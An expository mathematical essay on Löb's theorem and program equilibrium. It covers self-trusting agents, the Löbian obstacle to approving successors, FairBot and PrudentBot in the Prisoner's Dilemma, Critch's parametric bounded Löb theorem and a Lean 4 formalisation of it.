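Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, thinks the problem is still serious for the idealised agents of philosophy and game theory. In the standard logic of belief, agents never believe a contradiction, and they believe this about themselves. Whenever they believe *p*, they also believe that they believe it (B*p* → BB*p*). If we allow them self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that they do believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach drops B*p* → BB*p*, which blocks Löb's proof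 and lets an agent believe in its own consistency without believing a contradiction. Dropping it seems reasonable, since people often don't know what they believe.

For knowledge, I don't think the remedy is enough.

Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that agents know every theorem. Together these lead to a contradiction if some sentence *p* is equivalent to "the agent does not know *p*". If the agent knows *p*, then *p* is true, so the agent doesn't know it. Hence the agent does not know *p*, which makes *p* true. But this proves *p*, so by the rule the agent knows it. Philosophers call this the paradox of the knower, and its derivation doesn't use the principle that Ahrenbach drops. His models show that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from his axioms alone, but they don't include sentences like *p*. *Forever Undecided* has a similar result for belief: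 a conceited reasoner who accepts such an equivalence becomes inconsistent even without the fourth condition.

So blanket self-trust is problematic even on weaker assumptions than Löb's. Someone with ordinary self-trust thinks that she is usually right, but does not claim, for every *p*, that if she believes *p* then *p* is true. Most people would say that at least one of their beliefs is false. Smullyan points out that this belief can't be mistaken, because if it were, it would itself be a false belief, which would make it true.

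Relying on a system is also different from proving that it is reliable. CUPOD(*k*) acts on the proofs it finds without needing a proof that S is sound. Critch and colleagues assume soundness from outside S when they show that CUPOD(*k*) never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. A reasoner who uses PA can adopt the rule "on proving □φ, accept φ". Since PA is sound, it proves □φ only when φ has a proof, so the rule adds no new theorems. The implication □φ → φ is stronger because it also applies when we have no proof of □φ.

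### Approving a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed how this causes trouble for an agent that must decide whether to build another agent. Suppose the first agent takes an action only if it can prove in S that the action is safe, and it wants a successor that follows the same rule with the same S. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the trust it needs as a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true. The first agent can prove that if the successor takes some action, S has a proof that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is safe, it needs □φ → φ, where φ is "this action is safe". It needs this in advance, for actions that the successor may choose in circumstances the first agent hasn't examined, but by Löb's theorem S proves it only where S already proves the action safe. A commenter on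 the LessWrong post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* concluded that a serious AI needs a formal system "with more oomph than PA". A stronger system lets the first agent approve a successor that uses a weaker one, as PA+1 can certify some of PA's proofs. But each successor must then use a weaker system than the agent that built it, so a line of agents that starts from PA+10 and drops one level each time reaches PA after ten generations.

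## Two programs that cooperate only on proof of cooperation

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent trying to approve its successor, but it helps a program that cooperates when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev described such a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, now known as FairBot, in a post on the forum LessWrong. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof in S that the opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Slepnev's program limited the length of the proofs, as does DUPOC(*k*), the bounded version of FairBot. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) removed the limit in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* so that Löb's theorem applies without modification.

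### FairBot against FairBot

Suppose two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if S proves that the other cooperates. The regress that seemed to rule out a proof about CUPOD comes up again. A proof about either program would apparently have to contain a proof about the other, and so on without end, so both proof searches should fail and both programs should defect.

This argument works only if every proof about what FairBot does has to retrace FairBot's search, and Löb's theorem supplies a proof that doesn't. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", let B be "the second cooperates with the first", and let φ be "A and B".

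1. Suppose S has a proof of φ. One more line turns it into a proof of B, and a different line turns it into a proof of A.
2. The first program searches for a proof of B. One exists, so the first program cooperates, and A is true.
3. The second program searches for a proof of A. One exists, so B is true as well.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the two programs' code and elementary facts about proofs, so S can carry them out. Hence ⊢ □φ → φ.
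5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ φ.
6. A proof of φ therefore exists, both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) assumes that the formal system S is sound in order to conclude from a proof of cooperation that the programs cooperate. That assumption is unnecessary here, because the existence of the proof is enough to make the programs cooperate, whatever else S may prove.

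If the two programs are exact copies, A and B are the same sentence, and FairBot's code gives ⊢ A ↔ □A, so A is a Henkin sentence.

The same reasoning doesn't prove that both programs defect. Let δ be "both defect", and suppose S has a proof of δ. To conclude that the programs do defect, we would also have to know that S has no proof that they cooperate. If S is consistent, it can't have both proofs, but S can't assume its own consistency, so this argument doesn't prove □δ → δ in S. In fact, if S proved □δ → δ by any argument, it would prove δ by Löb's theorem, and since it also proves φ, it would be inconsistent. Cooperation and defection differ because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't, and S can prove that a proof exists whenever one does but generally can't prove that none exists.

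### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

Like CliqueBot, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. To see why, suppose FairBot cooperates with Y. FairBot's code cooperates only if S proves that Y cooperates with FairBot. Since S is sound, Y does cooperate with FairBot.

Only the last sentence uses soundness, and it needs only what Levine assumes, that whatever PA proves about the outputs of the programs in question is true. If Y always halts, consistency is enough, because each step of Y's computation can be proved in S. If Y in fact defected, S would therefore prove both that Y defects and that Y cooperates, and would be inconsistent.

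For opponents whose actions depend on unlimited searches, consistency is not enough to protect FairBot from exploitation. Suppose FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent, but the added axiom is false. If the opponent cooperates exactly when PA proves 0 = 1, it always defects, because PA does not prove 0 = 1. But FairBot's unsound system proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets 0 while the opponent gets 3.

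If S is sound, unexploitability also makes a pair of FairBots stable. A player facing FairBot can't get 3 by submitting a different program, because FairBot would have to cooperate with a defector. The most the player can get is 2, which submitting FairBot already achieves. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium when neither player gains by submitting a different one.

### Programs written differently

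A pair of CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, is also a program equilibrium. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each came up with this program in the 1980s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, point out that Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee's was a formula of recursion theory, the mathematical theory of computation. The two programs would defect against each other because they aren't exact copies, even though they share the same idea and purpose.

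A CliqueBot could include a list of other acceptable programs, but its author would have to anticipate each one and check in advance that it cooperates back. FairBot does this checking itself. The six steps above don't require the two programs to have the same text, so they also work for FairBots written in different programming languages.

The two programs don't need to use the same formal system. Suppose the first searches for proofs in S₁ and the second in S₂, and PA proves that both systems prove everything PA proves. Let φ again be "both cooperate". If PA proves φ, then so do S₁ and S₂, so both searches succeed and φ is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, which gives ⊢ □φ → φ for provability in PA, and then ⊢ φ by Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues note that S₁ and S₂ may contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA+1, whose extra axiom is "PA is consistent", cooperates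 with one that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent", because the proof they need uses only PA, which both systems include.

### Computing the outcome of a match

Finding a proof by hand for every pairing would be tedious. Barasz and colleagues avoid it for a large class of programs, which they call modal agents. Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y". FairBot's code amounts to

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).

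A modal agent is a program that we can describe by a formula built from □ and the ordinary logical connectives, in which every mention of the opponent's action is inside a □. The formula may refer to the opponent's actions against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot are modal agents. CliqueBot is not, because a modal agent must treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike, and CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself but not with a reformatted copy.

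When two modal agents play each other, their formulas refer to each other's actions, which gives a pair of equations. The de Jongh–Sambin fixed-point theorem implies that all solutions are equivalent, so the outcome depends on no detail of the code except the formulas.

We can find the solution with a Kripke model, which here is a chain of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □φ is true at a level exactly when φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every sentence of the form □φ is true there, including □(0 = 1). Level 0 therefore represents the situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. These situations are imaginary, but PA can't rule them out. They correspond to structures with the nonstandard numbers that prevent PA from getting from □φ to φ.

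We can then read off three facts about any sentence built from □, 0 = 1 and the logical connectives:

- The sentence is true if it holds at every level from some point on, because PA, PA+1, PA+2 and the rest are all in fact consistent.
- PA proves it if it holds at every level.
- PA+*n* proves it if it holds at every level from *n* up.

When FairBot plays DefectBot, DefectBot defects at every level. FairBot cooperates at level 0, because everything is provable there, so "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" is true. At each higher level, FairBot cooperates only if DefectBot cooperates at every level below. DefectBot defects at level 0, so FairBot defects at level 1 and above.

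| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot against FairBot** | D | D | D | D |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |

FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot, as it should. PA+1 proves this, but PA doesn't, because of the C at level 0. In ordinary terms, FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, it lacks such a proof exactly when it is consistent.

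Two FairBots both cooperate at level 0. At level 1, each cooperates because the other cooperates at level 0, and this repeats at every level. The outcome is mutual cooperation, and PA proves it, which agrees with the argument from Löb's theorem.

The calculation always ends. A sentence □φ is true at level 0, and once φ fails at some level, □φ is false at all higher levels, so it changes at most once. Each match involves finitely many such sentences, and once none of them changes from one level to the next, none will change again. Two of the authors wrote a program that computes outcomes and used it to check the paper's results. According to *A primer on provability logic*, deciding what is provable in this logic can take very long in the worst case (the problem is PSPACE-complete), but the program was fast enough for the agents in the paper.

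### PrudentBot and its stronger second check

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although defecting would give it 3. Barasz and colleagues argue that this is a fault rather than decency, using the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could defect by mutating and putting the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks the person should infect others in return. LaVictoire makes the same point about rocks that happen not to fall on us in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, his LessWrong post about the paper. If we care about the other player's welfare, our payoffs are different and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. I find this convincing as a reading of the payoff table, though it offers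 little guidance on how to treat trusting people.

The authors' improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with X exactly when both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The first check makes PrudentBot unexploitable, by the same argument as for FairBot. The second excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

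PrudentBot needs a third program. Suppose a modal agent X's action depends only on how its opponent acts against X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. X's formula therefore has the same input in both cases, so X cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

The second check uses PA+1 because of the C at level 0 in the table above. PA can't prove that a program which cooperates only on finding a proof will fail to find one, so it can't prove that FairBot or PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. A PrudentBot that used PA for both checks would therefore defect against FairBot and against its own copy. PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent, which lets it prove that both programs defect against DefectBot.

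Once the second check succeeds in a match between two PrudentBots, PA can confirm that PA+1 has the required proof, so only the first check remains open. That leaves PrudentBot(PrudentBot) ↔ □PrudentBot(PrudentBot), which is Henkin's sentence again, so both programs cooperate. The other outcomes follow from the levels of the model, where the second check succeeds at a level if X defects against DefectBot at all lower levels except level 0.

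| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D |

In the last row, PrudentBot still cooperates at level 1, because the second check skips level 0, the only lower level. At level 2, the second check covers level 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the check fails. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3.

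PrudentBot sometimes defects against a program it could safely have cooperated with. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* considers a variant of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that *PA proves* that the opponent cooperates. Like FairBot, this variant is unexploitable and cooperates with its copy. Against DefectBot, it cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects only from level 2 up, so PA+1 can't prove that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against the variant, the variant defects in return, and both get 1 instead of 2. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for its second check would cooperate with the variant. Barasz and colleagues remark that using a much stronger system for the second check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without becoming exploitable, since the first check protects it from exploitation.

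No single proof system lets a program cooperate with every suitable partner. FairBots can be defined in a series, each looking for proofs only in a stronger system than the one before. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with any program past some point in the series. No program does best against every opponent either, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

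### Searches that never end

FairBot's rule has the form "if a proof exists, cooperate; otherwise, defect". A program that searches for a proof without limit could never carry out the second half. Against its copy, such a FairBot would eventually find the proof and cooperate. Against DefectBot there is no proof to find, so it would search forever and never defect.

No program can compute FairBot's action against every opponent. For any sentence θ, take an opponent that searches for a proof of θ in PA and cooperates if it finds one. FairBot cooperates with this opponent exactly when PA proves θ. We could therefore use a program that always computed FairBot's action to determine, for every sentence, whether PA proves it, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that. FairBot and PrudentBot are well-defined mathematical functions from opponents to actions, but they are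 not programs that anyone can run. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore assume that their agents can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable.

Both 2014 papers treat this as a convenience. They state that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length are well known among logicians, and that with the right parameters all their theorems hold for programs with such a limit. In April 2021 Barasz and colleagues updated their paper to say that versions of its results for such programs had yet to be proved.

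## Löb's theorem for proof searches that stop

FairBot's search for a proof has no limit, so no computer can run it. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch asked whether FairBot's cooperation with a copy of itself is just a side effect of this unlimited search. Infinite objects often behave in ways that finite ones can't. For example, an infinite set can be the same size as one of its own parts, and an infinitely detailed image can contain exact smaller copies of itself. Perhaps an infinite reasoner can also model itself more completely than any finite one could, and a program with a limit on proof length would find no proof and defect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Critch worked, reported in *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016) that other readers of the FairBot results had the same worry.

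The 2014 papers express more confidence than Critch did that their results would hold under a length limit. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he recalls that several people told him they expected programs with a length limit to behave like FairBot, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He remarks that a result is sometimes hard to write up because it is false. He eventually proved the expected result himself in the preprint *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

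### Why one length limit is not enough

The simplest bounded version of the theorem would fix a number *k* and put □<sub>k</sub> in place of □:

if ⊢ □<sub>k</sub>φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

This is false for every consistent S, because S proves □<sub>k</sub>φ → φ for *every* sentence φ. There are two cases:

- If φ has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then S proves φ, and therefore also □<sub>k</sub>φ → φ.
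- If φ has no such proof, S can go through all the strings of at most *k* symbols and confirm that none of them proves φ. So S proves ¬□<sub>k</sub>φ, and therefore □<sub>k</sub>φ → φ.

In particular, S proves □<sub>k</sub>(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If the simple version were true, S would prove 0 = 1.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem still holds. For each *k* separately, S proves that no proof in S of at most *k* symbols ends in a contradiction. S can't prove its own consistency, which is the single statement that no proof in S of any length ends in a contradiction.

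Critch gives the example of a FairBot that searches for proofs of up to 10<sup>100</sup> symbols. Let φ be the statement that it cooperates with its copy. From the source code, S proves □<sub>k</sub>φ → φ for *k* = 10<sup>100</sup>, but we have just seen that S proves as much for every sentence, so this can't be enough to establish φ. The original form of Löb's theorem needs □φ → φ, without the limit. That doesn't follow from the source code, because a proof longer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols would not make the program cooperate.

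But the implication takes much longer to prove for 0 = 1 than for this φ. The proof above for 0 = 1 goes through every string of up to *k* symbols, so it is vastly longer than *k*. For the program, we only need to read a few lines of code, and the proof hardly gets longer as *k* grows. Löb's argument still works if the proof of □<sub>k</sub>φ → φ is much shorter than *k*. Critch guarantees this by requiring one proof that covers infinitely many values of *k*.

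### The parametric theorem

Let p[k] be a formula with one free variable *k*, such as "DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with DUPOC(*k*)". It stands for a family of sentences, one for each number. Let *f* be an increasing function that a computer can calculate and that eventually exceeds every constant multiple of log *k*. (All logarithms here are to base 2, and ∀k means "for every number *k*".) The parametric bounded Löb theorem states:

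**if, for some number k₁, ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□<sub>f(k)</sub>p[k] → p[k]), then there is a number k₂ such that ⊢ ∀k > k₂ p[k].**

The function *f* gives the length of proof that would make p[k] true. For DUPOC(*k*) and CUPOD(*k*), *f*(*k*) is simply *k*.

If we choose 0 = 1 for every p[k], we get a bounded form of Gödel's theorem. If S proves, for all large *k* at once, that it has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most *f*(*k*) symbols, then S proves 0 = 1. In the 1980s, the Czech logician Pavel Pudlák studied how long the proofs of such consistency statements must be. Critch says that he could probably have derived the cooperation result quickly from Pudlák's work, except that the sentences about his programs refer to the length of the proofs being written about them. He spent most of his effort getting around that.

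The theorem also depends on how compactly S can write numbers. PA's own name for a number *k* is 0 followed by *k* marks, so just stating a sentence about DUPOC(*k*) would use up the whole budget. S therefore needs binary numerals, which take about log *k* symbols. Given a proof of "for every *k*, p[k]", we can then prove p[k] for a particular *k* by adding a few lines that contain the numeral for *k*. The length of the whole proof is a fixed length plus some constant times log *k*.

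The bounded theorem must also account for the work of checking a proof inside S. By D1, if φ has a proof, then S proves □φ. The length of this second proof depends on the coding. With Gödel's prime powers, the formula 0 = 0 has the code 2430, so the code of any proof that starts with 0 = 0 contains the factor 2<sup>2430</sup>, which has 732 digits. Longer formulas produce far larger numbers. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, the 2019 journal version of Critch's work, cites papers on much more compact codings.

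Critch and colleagues assume in their 2022 paper that if φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, S can prove □<sub>ℓ</sub>φ in at most *b*ℓ symbols, for some constant *b*. The growth condition stated above relies on this linear bound. The theorem also holds if proving □<sub>ℓ</sub>φ takes more symbols, but then *f* has to grow faster.

### The proof, with lengths

The proof follows the eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem, with a length limit attached to each □. For concreteness, let *f*(*k*) = *k*, as for DUPOC(*k*), and let *g*(*k*) be (log *k*)², rounded down. The smaller limit, *g*(*k*), applies to proofs of the auxiliary sentence Ψ.

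A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a free variable gives a single formula Ψ[k] that S proves equivalent, for every *k*, to "if Ψ[k] has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols, then p[k]". The formula refers to the sentence Ψ[k] for a particular *k* by describing the result of substituting the numeral for *k* into Ψ. This substitution is a mechanical operation on code numbers.

Each line below holds for all sufficiently large *k*, and a single proof in S covers all such *k*. The constant *c* may differ each time it appears.

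1. ⊢ □<sub>k</sub>p[k] → p[k]. This is the hypothesis.
2. ⊢ Ψ[k] ↔ (□<sub>g(k)</sub>Ψ[k] → p[k]). This is the fixed point.
3. ⊢ □<sub>c log k</sub>(Ψ[k] → (□<sub>g(k)</sub>Ψ[k] → p[k])). Line 2 has a proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular *k* takes a constant times log *k* symbols.
4. ⊢ □<sub>g(k)</sub>Ψ[k] → □<sub>g(k) + c log k</sub>(□<sub>g(k)</sub>Ψ[k] → p[k]). If Ψ[k] has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols, we can join it to the proof from line 3.
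5. ⊢ □<sub>g(k)</sub>Ψ[k] → □<sub>b·g(k)</sub>□<sub>g(k)</sub>Ψ[k]. We can also check the same proof inside S, at linear cost.
6. ⊢ □<sub>g(k)</sub>Ψ[k] → □<sub>h(k)</sub>p[k], where *h*(*k*) = (1 + *b*)*g*(*k*) + *c* log *k*. Joining the proofs from lines 4 and 5 gives a proof of p[k].
7. ⊢ □<sub>g(k)</sub>Ψ[k] → □<sub>k</sub>p[k]. For large *k*, *h*(*k*) is less than *k*, because a multiple of (log *k*)² grows much more slowly than *k*.
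8. ⊢ □<sub>g(k)</sub>Ψ[k] → p[k]. From lines 7 and 1.
9. ⊢ Ψ[k]. From line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 2.
10. ⊢ □<sub>N + c log k</sub>Ψ[k]. Line 9 has one finite proof that covers all large *k*. Let *N* be its length. Applying it to a particular *k* adds a constant times log *k*.
11. ⊢ □<sub>g(k)</sub>Ψ[k]. For large *k*, *N* + *c* log *k* is less than (log *k*)².
12. ⊢ p[k]. From lines 8 and 11.

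Line 11 requires *g*(*k*) to be large enough to allow an actual proof of Ψ[k], while line 7 requires it to be small enough that a proof of length *g*(*k*) can be checked within the budget *k*. Choosing *g*(*k*) = (log *k*)² satisfies both requirements when *k* is large. The threshold k₂ is a value of *k* large enough for all the inequalities to hold.

The regress that seemed to rule out a proof about DUPOC(*k*) doesn't arise here either, because the proof of Ψ[k] doesn't contain a proof of length *k* or retrace the program's search. It covers every large *k* and is *N* symbols long, where *N* doesn't depend on *k*.

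Line 12 proves that p[k] holds for all large *k*, but DUPOC(*k*) needs a proof about its own *k* that fits in its budget. Applying the general proof to that *k* gives one whose length is again a fixed amount plus a constant times log *k*, which is less than *k* once *k* is large enough. The program therefore finds a proof and cooperates. As with FairBot, this doesn't require S to be sound.

The two programs don't need equal budgets. Critch reports that if each program searches up to its own budget plus a small allowance for the size of its input, a program with budget *m* cooperates with one of budget *n* whenever *m* and *n* are both above some threshold. The first program needs the allowance because it has to prove a sentence that mentions *n*, and if *n* is greater than 2<sup>m</sup>, the numeral alone takes more than *m* symbols.

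The theorem doesn't cover the whole theory of modal agents, though. It deals with statements that come true if a proof exists, but PrudentBot must also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which may depend on another search failing. In 2022, three years after the journal article, Critch and colleagues were still unsure whether the available logic was enough to give bounded versions of all the modal agents. This explains the note that Barasz and colleagues added to their paper in 2021.

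### How fast the budget must grow

The 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues states a weaker growth condition than the theorem above. It requires only that, for some positive constant *c*, *f*(*k*) exceeds *c* log *k* for all large *k*, whereas the 2016 preprint requires *f* to outgrow every constant multiple of log *k*.

The weaker condition isn't enough for the theorem. Let *f*(*k*) be half of log *k*, rounded down, which meets the condition with *c* = ¼, and let p[k] be the false sentence *k* ≠ *k*. Writing *k* in binary takes more than log *k* digits, and a proof has to contain the sentence it proves, so any proof of p[k] would have more than *f*(*k*) symbols. S can prove this for all *k* at once, so it also proves □<sub>f(k)</sub>p[k] → p[k], whose "if" part is always false. If the theorem held under the weaker condition, S would then prove *k* ≠ *k* for all large *k*.

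The stronger condition matters at line 11 of the proof. The constant in front of log *k* depends on how often *k* appears in the proof of Ψ[k], and Ψ depends on *g*. We can't know the constant before we choose *g*, so *g* has to outgrow every multiple of log *k*, and *f* has to outgrow *g*. The slip doesn't affect the results about programs, where *f*(*k*) is *k* or *k*/2.

The 2022 wording also leaves out a condition. Line 7 requires *S to prove* that *h*(*k*) is less than *f*(*k*) for large *k*, and it isn't enough for this to be true. Suppose a program calculates *f*(*k*) by searching the numbers up to *k* for the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S. If it finds one, it returns 0. Otherwise, it returns *k*. Since S is consistent, the program always returns *k*, so *f* grows fast enough. Now let p[k] be "no number up to *k* codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If p[k] is false, then *f*(*k*) is 0, and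 no proof has zero symbols, so □<sub>f(k)</sub>p[k] is false too. This argument can be carried out in S, so S proves □<sub>f(k)</sub>p[k] → p[k] for all *k*. But S can't prove p[k] for all large *k*, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

This example is as contrived as Kreisel's formulas for provability and exploits the same weakness, which is that S cannot always prove that two descriptions of the same function are equivalent. When *f*(*k*) is written as *k*, S can prove that it outgrows (log *k*)².

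### Could the threshold be a nonstandard number?

In July 2016, a few months after the preprint appeared, Stevens objected in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* that the theorem might be true and still not apply to real programs. He worried that the threshold might be one of the nonstandard numbers that PA's axioms can't exclude. The theorem would then apply only to FairBots with nonstandard budgets, not to the ones we can run.

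The proofs could have the same defect. Stevens imagines a chain of statements in which the first is an axiom and each implies the next. For any ordinary number *n*, we can prove the *n*th statement by writing out *n* steps. A nonstandard structure also contains a "proof" with *K* steps, where *K* is a nonstandard number. From our point of view, this "proof" is infinitely long. If the programs' proofs of cooperation were like this, the programs would never find them.

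I don't think the objection succeeds. We find the threshold k₂ from outside S, rather than relying on a theorem of S that such a number exists. We do this by comparing (log *k*)² with quantities such as *N*, the number of symbols in a proof that we could write down. These are all ordinary numbers, and so is k₂. So S has an ordinary, finite proof, containing a numeral for k₂, of "for all *k* greater than k₂, p[k]". DUPOC(*k*) generates and checks strings of symbols, including the proof it needs, rather than working inside a structure that might turn out to be nonstandard.

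Stevens would have a point if S proved only that *some* threshold exists. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", for example, proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but no ordinary number does. In the version of the theorem that Stevens quotes, however, the threshold is already outside the ⊢. The 2022 version is clearer, because Critch and colleagues say explicitly that k₁ and k₂ are natural numbers. It also requires the hypothesis only for *k* above k₁, rather than for every *k* as in the version Stevens quotes.

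### A version checked by computer

Until 2026, the parametric theorem relied on assumptions about the efficiency of an unspecified proof system. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved a version for a specific system. They wrote the proof in Lean 4, a language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

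Their system is PA with two extra constants for the actions C and D, and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. A proof is a tree of steps, and its length includes every symbol of the statement reached at each step. As a result, a proof is never shorter than the sentence it proves, and only finitely many proofs have any given length. The arguments above depend on both facts.

Duclaux and colleagues state the theorem only for *f*(*k*) = *k*, so they don't need a separate growth condition. They conclude that p[k] has a proof of at most *k* symbols for all *k* above some threshold, which already includes the final step of showing that the proof fits within the program's budget.

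The main difference from the earlier work is that they proved a bound on the length of checking a proof instead of assuming that it is linear. If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, then S proves □<sub>ℓ</sub>φ with a proof of length at most a constant times ℓ<sup>16</sup>, and S can also prove this about itself. The theorem still holds because the proof of Löb's theorem requires checking only very short proofs, whose length is a power of log *k*. Raising that length to the 16th power gives another power of log *k*, which is still smaller than *k* when *k* is large enough.

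Most of the work went into this one assumption. The project has about 159,000 lines of Lean and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months:

| Part of the project | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| The system S, and Löb's theorem assuming a bound on the cost of checking | 23,000 |
| The bound on the cost of checking | 96,000 |
| Outcomes of matches between 12 programs | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information about each other | 14,000 |
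| Reading guide and audit | 6,000 |

The proof of the bounded theorem above takes twelve lines if we assume linear checking. It is easy to see informally that S can check a proof, but a formal proof of this has to handle the arithmetic of the coding and account for the length of every step.

AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code, while the researchers designed the definitions, the statements of the theorems and the overall structure. We don't need to trust the agents, because the kernel checks what they write. But it can't check whether a definition captures what its author meant. If the definition of proof length were wrong, for example, the kernel could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Duclaux and colleagues therefore list the ten definitions that a reader has to inspect. They rely on an existing Lean library for the basic logic and assume nothing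 beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

I find this convincing support for the theorem in the case that matters most, where the budget is *k*. It also shows that the theorem holds for a specific proof system without assuming that the work of checking grows linearly. It doesn't settle the general theorem for every function *f*, and the proof shows that a threshold for *k* exists without calculating it.

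### How large is large enough?

To illustrate the effect of the degree 16, suppose the auxiliary budget is (log *k*)², as in the proof above, and checking a proof of ℓ symbols takes exactly ℓ<sup>16</sup> symbols. If we ignore all other overhead and constants, line 7 requires (log *k*)<sup>32</sup> to be less than *k*. This simplified condition does not give the actual threshold.

| Budget *k* | Auxiliary budget (log *k*)² | Cost of checking | Is it less than *k*? |
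|---|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>32</sup> | 2<sup>10</sup> | 2<sup>160</sup> | No |
| 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>12</sup> | 2<sup>192</sup> | No |
| 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>14</sup> | 2<sup>224</sup> | No |
| 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>16</sup> | 2<sup>256</sup> | Equal |
| 2<sup>512</sup> | 2<sup>18</sup> | 2<sup>288</sup> | Yes |

So on these assumptions the argument works only for *k* above 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. No computer could store a proof of that length, let alone search all the shorter strings first. With linear checking, the same calculation would require (log *k*)² < *k*, which is true for every *k* above 16.

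Neither figure is realistic, because the constants matter a lot. Line 11 requires the auxiliary budget to be greater than *N*, the length of the general proof of Ψ[k]. If *N* were a million symbols, (log *k*)² would exceed it only for *k* above 2<sup>1000</sup>. Using the 17th root of *k* as the auxiliary budget would lower this threshold. It grows slowly enough for line 7, since its 16th power is less than *k*, and it exceeds a million once *k* is above 10<sup>102</sup>, or about 2<sup>339</sup>. If checking were linear, we could use the square root of *k* instead, and line 11 would hold for *k* above 10<sup>12</sup>.

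All these numbers are limits on a method of proof. Degree 16 is an upper bound, and nobody has shown that checking requires that much. There may also be a much shorter proof of cooperation that doesn't follow the twelve lines. DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with its copy if *any* suitable proof fits into *k* symbols, so the true threshold could be far lower. The only obvious lower limit is that the budget must have room for the sentence the program is trying to prove.

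Levine's 2026 survey lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. He first asks a more general question about the ordinary theorem. Given a proof of □φ → φ with *k* symbols, how long is the shortest proof of φ? The eleven-line proof suggests part of the answer. Only line 10, which derives □Ψ from the proof of Ψ, requires checking a proof that depends on the given one. If the length of this check is polynomial in the length of the proof being checked, the proof of φ should be at most polynomially longer than the proof of □φ → φ. A bound with explicit constants for a standard system is still missing. Levine says it would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

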